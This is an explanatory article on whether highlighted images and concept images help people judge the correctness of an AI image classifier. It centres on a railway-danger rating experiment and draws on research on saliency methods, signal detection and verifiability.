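# Can people tell from a highlighted image and a concept image whether an AI classification is correct?

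## What the rater sees and what is being judged

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as dog or cat, or healthy or diseased tissue. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and return a label without an explanation. Research on explainable AI (XAI) tries to provide one, and two of its main products for pictures are the highlighted image and the concept image. A highlighted image, also known as a heatmap or saliency map, is the classified picture with a coloured overlay on the areas that supposedly drove the decision. A concept image is a set of snippets from other pictures that activate the network in a similar way, and is meant to show what the network picked up in those areas. Whether either image helps people tell right decisions from wrong ones has to be tested.

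In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) showed 33 people both a highlighted image and a concept image in a railway safety setting. In one trial, the first screen shows a photograph of a person walking on railway tracks and the AI's decision, "not dangerous". The participant clicks one of two buttons to say whether the AI has decided correctly. The second screen shows the photograph again on the left, with a red-to-blue heatmap over the person and the title "These are the areas the AI has attended to". On the right are five snippets of other people near tracks, titled "Concept: This is what the AI has seen". Below both images, the participant answers the question "How well has the AI done its job?" by clicking on a slider from "very poorly" to "very well", which records a whole number from 0 to 100. On the third screen, the participant types a short name for the concept and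 a reason for the score. Sixty such trials took between one and two and a half hours.

Müller made every decision, heatmap and set of snippets by hand, without an AI, so that each kind of snippet could appear with each kind of scene and with both decisions. But because no network produced the label, there is no fact about which features a network used. The experiment can therefore show how people respond to an explanation, but not whether they can use one to tell how a real model works.

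The trial also collects two different judgements. A click on "correct decision" is a judgement about the label. The slider rating is less specific, because the instructions allowed participants to base it on any mix of the decision's correctness, how well the snippets fit the photograph, and how well the snippets fit the decision.

### Why "dangerous" is harder to label than "dog"

Researchers developed most of these explanations for convolutional neural networks, which receive a picture as a grid of numbers. The network slides small filters across the grid, and each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever its pattern occurs. Filters in early layers respond to edges and patches of colour. Later filters work on the output of earlier ones and respond to larger things such as wheels, faces or fur. The last layers turn these feature maps into one score per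 category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the filters until the scores match the labels that people have given to a large set of pictures. The network can learn to rely on any feature that went along with the label in those pictures, even one that a person wouldn't use.

In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies on saliency maps, Müller (2024) describes ordinary image classification as a fairly objective task, where predictions are clearly right or wrong.

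"Dangerous" is a more abstract category than "dog". *Seeing the Intangible* (Martinez Pandiani and Presutti, 2023) surveyed attempts to classify pictures by abstract content and found a rough consensus on three tiers of meaning. The lowest tier contains colours, edges and textures, and the middle tier contains objects and people. The top tier contains actions and relationships, on which viewers still tend to agree, and abstract concepts, on which they agree much less. Danger is one of the survey's examples. The word doesn't refer to a single bounded object in the picture, and its meaning varies more than that of "dog", both between people and for the same person on different occasions.

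The objects in a railway scene therefore reveal very little about how dangerous it is. A person in a dark coat is an ordinary sight on a platform but an emergency between the rails. The danger depends on what the person is doing and where they are in relation to the track. It also depends on factors the image doesn't show. In *Beyond object identification*, Müller and Schmidt (2024) interviewed 33 train drivers and noted that a still image could receive any danger rating from 1 to 10, depending on the train speed and similar factors that the driver assumed.

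In *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026), three raters watched the same five-second clips, mostly from dashboard cameras, and decided whether to issue a warning. Any two raters gave the same answer 81.9% of the time, but they picked the same step on a five-step risk scale only 58.7% of the time. Their rankings were closer than the second figure suggests. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that gives credit for near misses, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about where to draw the line, and less of it about which moments are worse. These raters could also see movement, so people judging a photograph have less to go on.

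Finished datasets tend to leave out this sort of disagreement. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) assembled 610 pictures and labelled each for whether it showed a hazard and whether it showed something out of place. The researchers labelled the pictures independently, met to discuss their differences, and dropped any picture on which they could not agree. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it means that the set measures a model's accuracy only on scenes where people can agree.

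AI systems also have trouble judging what is hazardous. Indukuri and colleagues tested vision-language models, general-purpose systems that take in both pictures and text, and found that they often mistake unusual things for dangerous ones. In one case, a model mistook ketchup on a person for blood. GPT-4.1, now an old model, identified 95% of the hazardous pictures without being given worked examples, but 31% of the pictures it called hazardous were not. Vasileva tested people and newer models by comparing their risk ratings one second before the annotated start of a hazard with their ratings half a second after it, giving one point if the rating rose and half a point if it stayed the same. Individual people averaged 0.73. Six frontier models scored between 0.06 and 0.18 lower, with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon coming closest.

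### From feature maps to a highlighted image

The best-known method for making a highlighted image comes from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). The paper had more than 20,000 citations by 2024, according to Müller's review.

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where the patterns already amount to something like parts of objects and still have a position in the picture. It takes one category, say "dangerous", and asks of every cell in every feature map how much the score for that category would rise if the value in the cell rose slightly. This quantity is the gradient. Averaging the gradients over all the cells of a map gives the map a single weight. The method then goes through the picture position by position, multiplies the value of each map by the weight of that map, adds up the products, and sets any negative total to zero:

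heatmap value = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Here A₁ is the value of the first feature map at that position and w₁ is that map's weight. In a network with only two feature maps, weighted 0.5 and −0.2, more of the first map's pattern raises the score for "dangerous" and more of the second's lowers it.

| Position | First map (weight 0.5) | Second map (weight −0.2) | Weighted sum | Heatmap value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
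| Cell A | 4 | 3 | 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Cell B | 1 | 5 | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 | 0 |

Cell A is highlighted and cell B is not. Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative totals because such areas probably belong to some other category. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks for which they give a figure. Software then smoothly stretches it over the whole picture, so the red highlighting on the rater's screen looks much more detailed than the map that was calculated.

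A Grad-CAM map shows which areas of an image raised the score for one particular category. If the map for "not dangerous" were red over a person walking on the tracks, that would mean the person had raised the "not dangerous" score. The caption in the railway experiment referred more vaguely to areas the AI had "attended to", so a rater could easily take the same red patch as a reassuring sign that the AI had detected the person.

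A worse problem is that Grad-CAM can highlight parts of a picture that cannot affect the output, because it gives each map only one weight. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that could not use the bottom 24% of the picture. They did this by cutting the connections from the lower part of the final feature maps to everything that followed. The network still learned to classify photographs well (the right answer was among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time), but Grad-CAM highlighted areas in the bottom 24%.

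The table shows how this can happen. Suppose the later layers don't use cell A. The gradients at cell A are then zero, but the gradients elsewhere can still average out to weights of 0.5 and −0.2, so Grad-CAM again gives cell A a value of 1.4. Most methods related to Grad-CAM have the same flaw, but HiResCAM avoids it by weighting each position separately.

Even an accurate overlay shows only where in the image the network is responding, not which feature there it is responding to. If a person on the tracks is highlighted in red, the network could be responding to the person's posture, an orange vest, or the strip of rail between the shoes.

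### Finding the snippets for a concept image

Concept images are meant to show what the network responded to. The methods for making them use different calculations, but they all find something inside the network that contributed to the decision, then search a collection of pictures for the patches that express it most strongly.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, look for that something in single channels. A channel is the part of a layer that produces one feature map. Their method passes the score of the chosen category backwards through the network as "relevance", dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a unit has 10 points of relevance and its two inputs supplied 3 and 1 of its total of 4, they receive 7.5 and 2.5 points.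 Adding up the points in each channel ranks the channels for this one decision. Blocking all but one channel in a layer during the backward pass produces a heatmap for that channel alone.

The second step is to retrieve patches. The older practice was to pick the pictures that activate a channel most. Achtibat and colleagues instead pick those in which the channel was most relevant to the prediction, because a channel can be very active without affecting the output much. In one of their examples, the network recognises a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. An ordinary heatmap highlighted the bird's head. The channels and their patches gave more detail, showing a red spot and black eyes at the head and a dotted texture on the body. The dots mattered most to the prediction.

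Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, do not tie a concept to a single channel. They gather the pictures that the network assigns to a category, wrongly assigned ones included, since the aim is to understand the network and not the people who labelled the data. They cut these pictures into crops and record the activations that each crop produces. The table of activations, A, has one row per crop and one column per channel. A technique called non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates it as a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

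A ≈ U × Wᵀ

Each column of W is a direction, or fixed blend of channels, that serves as a concept. Each row of U records how much of each concept a crop contains. A crop of a railway scene might be mostly "rails" with a little "gravel", though CRAFT doesn't name the concepts. CRAFT measures which concepts matter by varying their amounts and calculating how much of the resulting change in the output is due to each. This share is called a Sobol index. The crops with the highest values in U for a concept become its snippets. If a person can't make sense of them, CRAFT can take the top tenth of the crops and split the concept further, using activations from an earlier layer.

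Their main example is a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a network labelled "shovel". A heatmap did little to explain the mistake. CRAFT found two influential concepts, which looked like dirt and ski pants, both common in pictures of people shovelling snow or soil. Both teams also tested their methods with human participants and got better results than with heatmaps on at least some tasks. *ConEx*, a method from 2026, combines the two kinds of explanation. It discovers concepts automatically and draws a map for each, showing where the concept appears in the picture and how it contributed to the prediction.

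The software outputs a direction and a few example patches. The viewer has to work out what the patches have in common and supply a name for it, such as "dirt" or "ski pants". Five patches showing people near tracks might have in common walking, being on the rails, or just being a person outdoors.

### Label, reasons, explanation and opinion

A label is correct if it matches the true label, assuming there is one. For railway scenes, somebody has to define the true labels in advance, for instance by a rule that anyone between the rails is in danger. A network can give the correct label for a bad reason. Suppose most of the dangerous scenes in its training data came from one shunting yard, and it learned to recognise the yard. It would correctly label an image of a person walking on the tracks there "dangerous", but only because it recognised the yard. Researchers call this shortcut learning.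 The same network would also label the empty yard "dangerous" and might miss a person on the tracks anywhere else.

It is just as possible for a network to use the right evidence and give the wrong label. It may use exactly what it should, the person's distance from the rails and walking direction, but put the threshold in the wrong place, so that it labels someone two steps from the track and heading for it "not dangerous". *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (2026) reports a related result for models that rated danger in pictures from a robot's camera and marked the relevant region with a box. Only one of the three models, Qwen, placed its boxes close to the reference boxes, and its boxes were not reliably better when it recognised high danger than when it missed it.

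Finding out what a model uses requires changing its input and seeing how its output changes. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated backgrounds and planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that tended to go with a certain garment. They then tested each network on the garment alone and on the shortcut alone, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first, so a negative result means that the network does better with the shortcut than with the garment. Vasileva did something similar with clips of real accidents, erasing the road user who caused the hazard and running the models again. Just before impact, the warning rate fell by 16.4 to 62.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of the remaining warnings came from clips where the erasure had failed, but some models still gave warnings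 on clean edits in which a human observer found nothing to act on. A rater with two explanatory images cannot run such a test, and may not be looking for bad reasons. In a second railway experiment, *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants did not seem to care whether the snippets suggested that the background had influenced the decision.

The rater does have the explanation, which may or may not be accurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. For the network that learned the shunting yard, an overlay on the person would look convincing but be unfaithful. A faithful overlay would highlight the sheds in the background, and although it would look absurd, it is the one that could help the rater notice the problem.

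A good-looking overlay can mislead in practice because developers can train for it. Dembinsky and colleagues compared several ways of teaching a network to rely on the garment. Methods that acted directly on the heatmap moved, on average, up to 14 percentage points more of its mass onto the garment, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the shortcut stopped working. Methods that changed the training pictures, for example by masking out everything except the garment, produced accuracy gains of up to 4.8 points in the same test. Neither approach reliably made the explanations more faithful. The pictures were small and synthetic, and no person rated them, so the exact figures will not carry over to railway scenes. Still, a heatmap that sits on the right object is weak evidence that the network depends on that object.

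Finally, the judgment depends on the rater's own opinion. Two people who understand the picture equally well can disagree about whether the person walking on the tracks should be labelled "not dangerous". One assumes that the person has seen the train and will step aside in time, and clicks "correct decision". The other doesn't assume this and clicks "incorrect decision". Müller expected such differences, so he sorted the trials by whether the participant agreed with the AI rather than by a "true" label. Agreement did not fully determine the score either, since participants who accepted a decision still rated the AI lower when the snippets had nothing to do with the tracks.

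Sorting by agreement is reasonable for a category like danger, but the scores then show only how people rate an AI they believe to be right or wrong. To learn whether people can spot a wrong label, a researcher would have to set the true labels beforehand and count how often the raters' clicks match them.

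## What the two images can reveal about a wrong decision in theory

When a researcher fixes the true labels and counts how often raters catch wrong classifications, the highlighted image and the concept image cannot, in theory, help a rater who already reads the photograph perfectly. The software computes both images from the photograph and the network. It takes the snippets from a collection of other pictures, but it would pick the same ones again given the same photograph, network and collection. It never looks up the photograph's true label, so anything the two images suggest about that label must already be in the photograph, for anyone able to see it there.

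Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove this for an ideal observer. This observer knows how often every combination of photograph, AI label and explanation goes with each true label, and always gives the answer with the best expected result. Write R for that expected result. Then:

R(photograph, AI label, explanation) = R(photograph, AI label) = R(photograph)

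Receiving the explanation can't raise R, because the observer could work it out unaided, and it can't lower R, because the observer could always ignore it. The same is true of the AI's label, provided that the photograph contains everything the network received.

Real raters fall short of this in ways the two images could help with. They may overlook a small figure in the shadow of a signal box, and a red patch can draw their eyes to it. Or they may see everything in the picture but not know how far to trust the AI, in which case the explanation might help them estimate that. Neither image can supply information the photograph lacks, such as the speed of an approaching train.

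Raters also need to know something about the task. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, prove that an explanation made from the model alone can help people predict what the model will do. But once people can see the model's label, such an explanation can't help them work out whether the label is right unless they add knowledge of their own. The paper's example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of characters with sport, but can't tell whether it should. A rater who knows about railways can object that a backpack has nothing to do with danger (Chen and colleagues call this relevance) or that standing closer to the rails should raise the danger, not lower it (mechanism).

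A rater who knows the true label, on the other hand, only has to compare it with the AI's label and needs no explanation. Explanations are useful between these two extremes, to raters who know enough to judge the AI's reasons but not enough to judge the scene directly. How wide this range is for railway photographs is an empirical question.

One way around the argument is to include information about the true labels in the explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how often the model is right when it relies on a particular feature. For example, a concept image could come with a note that the model's label was right for 62% of the test pictures in which this concept dominated. Ordinary highlighted images and concept images don't include this information.

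### What an explanation is worth

In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is the best expected result with it minus the best expected result without it. If 30 of 100 scenes are dangerous and each right answer earns one point, someone who knows only these numbers does best by calling every scene "not dangerous", which earns 70 points. If an ideal observer earns 95 points with the photographs and 80 with only the concept images, the photographs are worth 25 points and the concept images alone are worth 10. But adding the concept images to the photographs leaves the score at 95, so they are worth nothing to an observer who already has the photographs.

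For people, the calculation uses their actual scores. If raters average 85 points with the photographs and 88 with the photographs and concept images, the concept images add 3 points. Guo and colleagues add a measure that researchers can estimate before showing anyone an explanation. It is how much an ideal observer could gain by using the explanation in addition to people's unaided answers. If the gain is close to zero, the explanation contains little that people hadn't already worked out.

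They applied these measures to two earlier experiments on text. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and example reviews by 8. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations' effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1, and the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own answers already reflected.

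The content of the real heatmap can explain only a small part of its accuracy gain on hotel reviews, because a heatmap over randomly chosen words also raised accuracy by 7 points. People judging these reviews without the AI were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would have improved their results.

### Four combinations of label and features

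The same problem arises with photographs, because an AI can have the right label without the right reason, or vice versa. In the cases below, both explanatory images are faithful, and a scene counts as dangerous if someone is on the track or could step onto it without noticing a train.

| Label | Features used | Scene and decision | Highlighted image | Concept image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | A man walks between the rails: "dangerous", because of his position | Red over the man and the rails | People on tracks |
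| Correct | Wrong | A woman sits on a platform bench: "not dangerous", because of her backpack | Red over the woman's upper body | Backpacks in various places |
| Wrong | Right | A boy stands beside the track, facing away from the train: "not dangerous", because the network gives his distance from the rails too much weight | Red over the boy and the track edge | People standing beside tracks |
| Wrong | Wrong | A worker walks on the track: "not dangerous", because of an orange vest | Red over the worker's upper body | Orange vests in various places |

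The highlighted image looks acceptable in all four cases, because the backpack and the vest are on the person the rater expects to see highlighted. The concept image reveals both items. But it gives the rater as much reason to doubt the label for the woman on the bench, which is correct, as the label for the worker on the track. A rater who rejects every decision with an odd concept image will therefore reject correct labels as well as wrong ones.

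In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) found real examples of all four combinations by measuring how much a heatmap overlaps with the area that people had marked as the object. Their strictest measure divides the area the two share by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. A network correctly recognised a trailer truck with a heatmap that closely matched the truck. It also correctly recognised an electric locomotive, but the heatmap was on the surrounding tracks. It wrongly labelled another picture "arctic fox" because of the snow, and it called a snowplough a pickup truck although the heatmap was on the vehicle. The measure compares only locations, so it would also give a high score to the network that relied on the orange vest.

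The boy beside the track is the hardest case for a rater because the network detected relevant things but weighed them badly, and neither image shows how it weighed them. Grad-CAM cannot show one error of this kind. The last layer of a network usually adds a fixed number to the score of each category. If that number is too high for "not dangerous", the network will give this label too often. But the fixed number doesn't affect the gradients, so the heatmap for "not dangerous" is the same whether the number is right or far too high.

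Omissions are nearly as hard to spot. A scene labelled "not dangerous" might contain a second child, half hidden at the edge of the track. If the network failed to detect the child, the overlay has no red there. The same is true if the network detected the child and counted this against "not dangerous", because Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero. Only a rater who has already noticed the child will wonder why the area is dark, and that rater knows the label is wrong.

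Concept images may be more useful for explaining false alarms. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) suggests studying whether people judge a false alarm differently when they can understand why it happened. For instance, snippets of signal posts would explain why a detector reported a person where there was only a post.

### Telling right from wrong and the tendency to accept

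Suppose an AI makes 100 decisions, 80 of them correct, and a rater accepts 85% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones.

| | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rater accepts | 68 | 12 |
| Rater rejects | 12 | 8 |

The rater judged 68 + 8 = 76 decisions correctly, fewer than the 80 they would have judged correctly by accepting everything without looking. But the rater isn't guessing, because someone who accepted 80 decisions at random would average 68 correct judgments.

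Signal detection theory separates the two things that are mixed together in the 76%. One is discrimination, the ability to tell correct decisions from wrong ones. The other is response bias, the general tendency to accept or reject. The theory assumes that each decision gives the rater some feeling of rightness, which varies along a bell curve. The curve for correct decisions sits higher than the curve for wrong ones, and the rater accepts whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

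d′ = z(share of correct decisions accepted) − z(share of wrong decisions accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.60) is 0.25, so d′ is about 0.78, where 0 would mean no discrimination. The bias, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values, or about −0.64. A negative c means a tendency to accept.

With the same ability, the rater could be slightly more accurate by accepting more of the AI's decisions. At a d′ of 0.78, the best threshold accepts about 98% of the correct decisions and 92% of the wrong ones. This gives an accuracy of about 80.5%, barely better than accepting everything. When an AI is right most of the time, checking its decisions doesn't improve overall accuracy much unless the rater is very good at spotting errors.

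However, accuracy counts all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong decision is more than one and a half times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the rater in the table does better than someone who accepts everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes. The test also needs enough wrong decisions. If there are only ten and the rater accepts none, z is infinite. The usual fix is to add half a case to the count and one to the total, so 0 out of 10 becomes 0.5 out of 11.

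An explanation can raise accuracy without improving discrimination. If a convincing overlay leads the same rater to accept 92% of the correct decisions and 73% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises from 76% to 79%, but d′ hardly changes because the rater has only become more trusting. A high d′ is not by itself evidence that the explanation helps, since a rater who reads railway scenes well will have a high d′ anyway. Testing the explanation requires comparing d′ with and without it.

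Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, made this kind of comparison with data from earlier experiments. They counted only the cases where a person's own answer differed from the AI's. Across ten datasets, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of such cases when the AI was right and in about 20% when it was wrong. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so these people discriminated poorly and leaned towards rejecting advice. Four of the datasets included explanations, in 16 conditions, and the explanations produced no clear overall change in discrimination or bias.

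### Can the rater check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason for such disappointing results. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their main example is an AI that draws a proposed path through a maze. Finding a path may take a long time, but following one is quick, so the person can accept the good answers and spend their effort on the bad ones. This works even if the AI did not find the path in the way it suggests, so Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision.

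Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and check whether people with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judge that the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. They did in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, so it is not an independent test. They judge that neither heatmaps nor similar example pictures allow verification.

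For highlighted images of railway scenes, that seems half right. The label "dangerous" means that something in the picture is dangerous. If the highlight marks a person between the rails whom the rater had missed, one look at the photograph is enough to confirm the label, just as a drawn path can confirm that a maze has a way out. "Not dangerous" is harder to verify, and its errors can kill someone. It means that nothing in the picture is dangerous, which a highlight can't show, so the rater still has to search the whole picture. Similarly, a drawn path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no other way out.

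A concept image reveals less, because its snippets show other places and other people and so contain no evidence about whether this person is on this track. At most, they can give a rater reason to distrust the AI's reasoning. But according to Fok and Weld, the AI may be wrong for a reason that looks credible, as with the boy beside the track, or right for a bad reason, as with the woman on the bench. Even a rater who correctly distrusts the reasoning must then judge the scene from scratch.

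Guo and colleagues think the verifiability claim is too strong. They argue that information can help people decide when to rely on their own judgement even if it proves nothing about a particular case. For example, a rater might learn over many trials that the AI is usually wrong when the snippets show orange vests, and then treat those snippets as a warning sign. This objection is fair, but the rater would need to find out afterwards which decisions had been wrong, and someone seeing the snippets for the first time wouldn't have that feedback.

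### Comparing the AI's explanation with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people compare an explanation they can't verify with the one they would have given themselves. In this theory, people start by assuming that the AI sees things as they do, so the closer the heatmap is to what they would have highlighted for a label, the more they believe that the AI chose that label.

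The theory puts this into Bayes' rule, which multiplies the initial belief in each label by how well the heatmap fits it:

belief in a label after seeing the heatmap ∝ initial belief × e^(−λ(1 − similarity))

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets how quickly the fit falls as the two maps diverge. In one hypothetical example, a person is 80% sure that the AI has chosen label A over label B. The heatmap has a similarity of 0.3 to the map the person would draw for A and 0.8 to the one they would draw for B. If λ is, say, 4, the person's belief that the AI chose A drops to 35%.

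To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, of which a network had classified 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants saw two possible labels, one of which was always correct, and guessed which the network had chosen. A control group of 41 people saw only the photographs, while 46 others also saw heatmaps. Separate groups outlined the areas they considered important for each label, and the researchers used these outlines as the human maps for the comparison.

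Without heatmaps, participants guessed in 73% of trials that the network had chosen the true label. Heatmaps made their guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate when the network had made a mistake, and about 3 points less accurate when it had been right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, the heatmap made the guesses worse. Across photographs, the theory's predictions closely matched the participants' results, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order.

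So heatmaps can reveal errors, at least when the two labels correspond to different areas of the image. In one photograph, the choice was between a toaster and a quill, and a heatmap highlighting the quill indicates that the network chose "quill". But these participants did not know which label the network had given, whereas participants in the railway trial see the label and judge whether it is right.

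"Dangerous" and "not dangerous" are also much less distinct than a toaster and a quill. Most people would probably outline the boy beside the track to justify either label. The heatmap then fits both labels equally well, so the two similarities cancel out in Bayes' rule and the person keeps the belief they started with. The theory therefore predicts that people will still assume the AI agrees with them when its error looks reasonable in this way.

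When the label is visible, the theory needs an extension, and the natural one is that people accept a label more readily if the explanation resembles their own. An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this. Participants saw a person's age and education, a made-up AI's prediction of whether that person earned more than $50,000, and a highlight on the feature that supposedly decided the prediction. Seventy participants believed that education matters more than age and that both go with higher income. When the prediction fitted these beliefs, they agreed with it 91% of the time if education was highlighted and 84% if age was, although the predictions were the same. When the prediction went against their beliefs, they agreed at most 25% of the time. The highlight therefore affected agreement much less than the prediction did.

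## The railway experiment with a highlighted image and a concept image

In the income experiment, people's agreement depended mostly on the prediction and only slightly on the highlight. Müller's railway experiment allows a similar comparison for photographs, because participants first accepted or rejected each label and then scored the AI while viewing its explanation.

The experiment is part of XRAISE, a project on how explainable AI could help people assess whether the AI in a train is safe. Germany's Federal Railway Authority funds the project from 2024 to 2026, according to TU Dresden's *New project* (2023). The 33 participants were people from the university's participant pool, not safety assessors, and they took part for course credit or €10 an hour. They were 20 to 68 years old, with an average age of 29, and 27 were women.

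Müller wanted to know whether people give an AI credit for generalising. A network that recognises danger only when someone is in mid-stride on the tracks would miss a person standing there. A network's concept images should therefore keep what makes a scene dangerous and vary the rest. Action Identification Theory, a psychological theory from 1987, gave some reason to expect that people would appreciate this. It holds that people usually prefer abstract descriptions of what someone is doing. They would rather say that a person is on the tracks, or is risking their life, than standing on one leg on a rail.

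### How the sixty trials worked

The photographs showed six scenarios: a person walking towards the tracks, walking on them, looking away while close to them, walking away from them, standing on a platform, or sitting on a platform bench. Müller chose ten similar photographs for each scenario from five collections of railway images. Within each scenario, every photograph had a different combination of one of five kinds of concept image and one of two labels. This gave 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 trials in random order, with no photograph repeated.

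This arrangement separates the effects of the label and the concept image, but it makes the AI inconsistent. The AI labeled people walking on the tracks "dangerous" in five trials and "not dangerous" in the other five. A participant who judged each scenario the same way every time would have accepted half of the AI's decisions. The scores therefore measure reactions to an AI that probably seemed wrong about half the time, and people might react differently to one that is usually right.

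In each trial, participants clicked to accept or reject the label before either explanatory image appeared. They could then look at both images for as long as they liked and switch the coloured overlay off and on with a key before scoring the AI.

Participants clicked to give their judgement before they saw the highlighted image and the concept image, so neither image could influence it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the explanations helped anyone catch a wrong label. To test this, Müller would have had to ask for the judgement again after showing the images, or compare these participants with a second group who saw the images before they clicked.

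The highlighted image also never varied in quality. In all sixty trials, Müller put the overlay on the people who mattered, never on an empty platform or a signal post. Any effect the highlight had was therefore present in every trial, so the differences between the scores come from the label and the concept image and can't show whether the highlight helped or hurt.

### Five kinds of concept image

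Müller distinguished two features of each scene. The person's relation to the tracks, meaning their position and direction of movement, was supposed to matter most for danger. The specific action, such as walking or standing, was supposed to matter less. The five kinds of concept image differ in which of the two they keep. For a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, they looked like this:

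| Concept type | The five snippets | What they would suggest about a real network |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | It responds to both the position and the action |
| Generalisation | People on tracks, doing different things | It responds to the position, whatever the action |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | It gets the position right but confuses walking with standing |
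| Wrong relation | People walking on, beside, across or away from tracks | It responds to walking, wherever the person is |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans, or in dark coats, with no relation to tracks | It responds to clothing |

The irrelevant snippets showed blue jeans when the label was "dangerous" and dark coats when it was "not dangerous".

Generalisations and wrong-action concepts both preserve the position but not the action. In a generalisation, the action varies between snippets, whereas a wrong-action concept systematically misrepresents it by showing the same incorrect action in all five. To tell them apart, a rater has to compare the snippets with one another as well as with the photograph. If half of the people on tracks in the picture collection were standing still, a network that ignored the action would retrieve five standing people only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵, or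 1 in 32). Retrieving five standing people is therefore a fairly good sign that the network is responding to standing in particular.

The contrast is clear for walking on the tracks but less so for some other scenarios. When the photograph showed a person close to the tracks and looking away, the wrong-action snippets showed people looking at the train. Someone who has seen the train is in much less danger, so this "less relevant" feature matters a lot. When the photograph showed a person walking away from the tracks, the wrong-action snippets showed people standing close to them, which changes the relation as well as the action. Some generalisations varied the action, while others varied the kind of place or the reason a person couldn't see the train. Müller acknowledges that these results can't be attributed to actions alone.

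### What Müller predicted and what happened

Müller expected participants to score the AI as highly for generalisations as for precise concepts, but their scores averaged 54.8 points for generalisations and 62.8 for precise concepts.

Müller also expected generalisations to score higher than wrong actions, since a flexible AI seems better than one that makes the same mistake every time. This prediction also failed. Wrong actions averaged 56.6 points, slightly more than generalisations, and the difference was far from statistically significant. With only 33 participants, the experiment could have missed a small true difference in either direction.

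The relation to the tracks had a much larger effect. As Müller had predicted, generalisations scored well above wrong relations, which averaged 39.9. The position of people relative to the tracks had also been important in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, where the simulated AI only had to detect people.

The last prediction was that irrelevant concepts would score lowest and that wrong relations would score no higher. Irrelevant concepts did score lowest, at 31.9. Müller counts the prediction as confirmed, but the part about wrong relations held only when the AI's label was "not dangerous". Overall, participants scored wrong relations (such as five people walking in various places near tracks) eight points higher than irrelevant concepts (such as five people in blue jeans), a significant difference.

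### One score for two judgements

The averages above combine decisions that participants accepted with ones they rejected. The table separates them. The first four columns of numbers come from Müller's results, and the last two are simple averages of those.

| Concept type | Accepted "dangerous" | Accepted "not dangerous" | Rejected "dangerous" | Rejected "not dangerous" | All accepted | All rejected |
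|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 90.8 | 86.5 | 40.7 | 33.1 | 88.7 | 36.9 |
| Generalisation | 78.5 | 76.3 | 38.5 | 25.7 | 77.4 | 32.1 |
| Wrong action | 81.3 | 74.7 | 37.4 | 33.1 | 78.0 | 35.3 |
| Wrong relation | 65.9 | 48.9 | 21.7 | 23.0 | 57.4 | 22.4 |
| Irrelevant | 44.3 | 50.5 | 18.3 | 14.4 | 47.4 | 16.4 |

Participants gave an average of about 47 points when they agreed with the label but the concept was irrelevant, and about 37 when they disagreed with the label but the concept was precise. This gap is not large, and participants varied widely, with standard deviations of 17 to 24 points in the four cells behind these two averages. Müller tested the differences between concept types, but not the difference between these two combinations.

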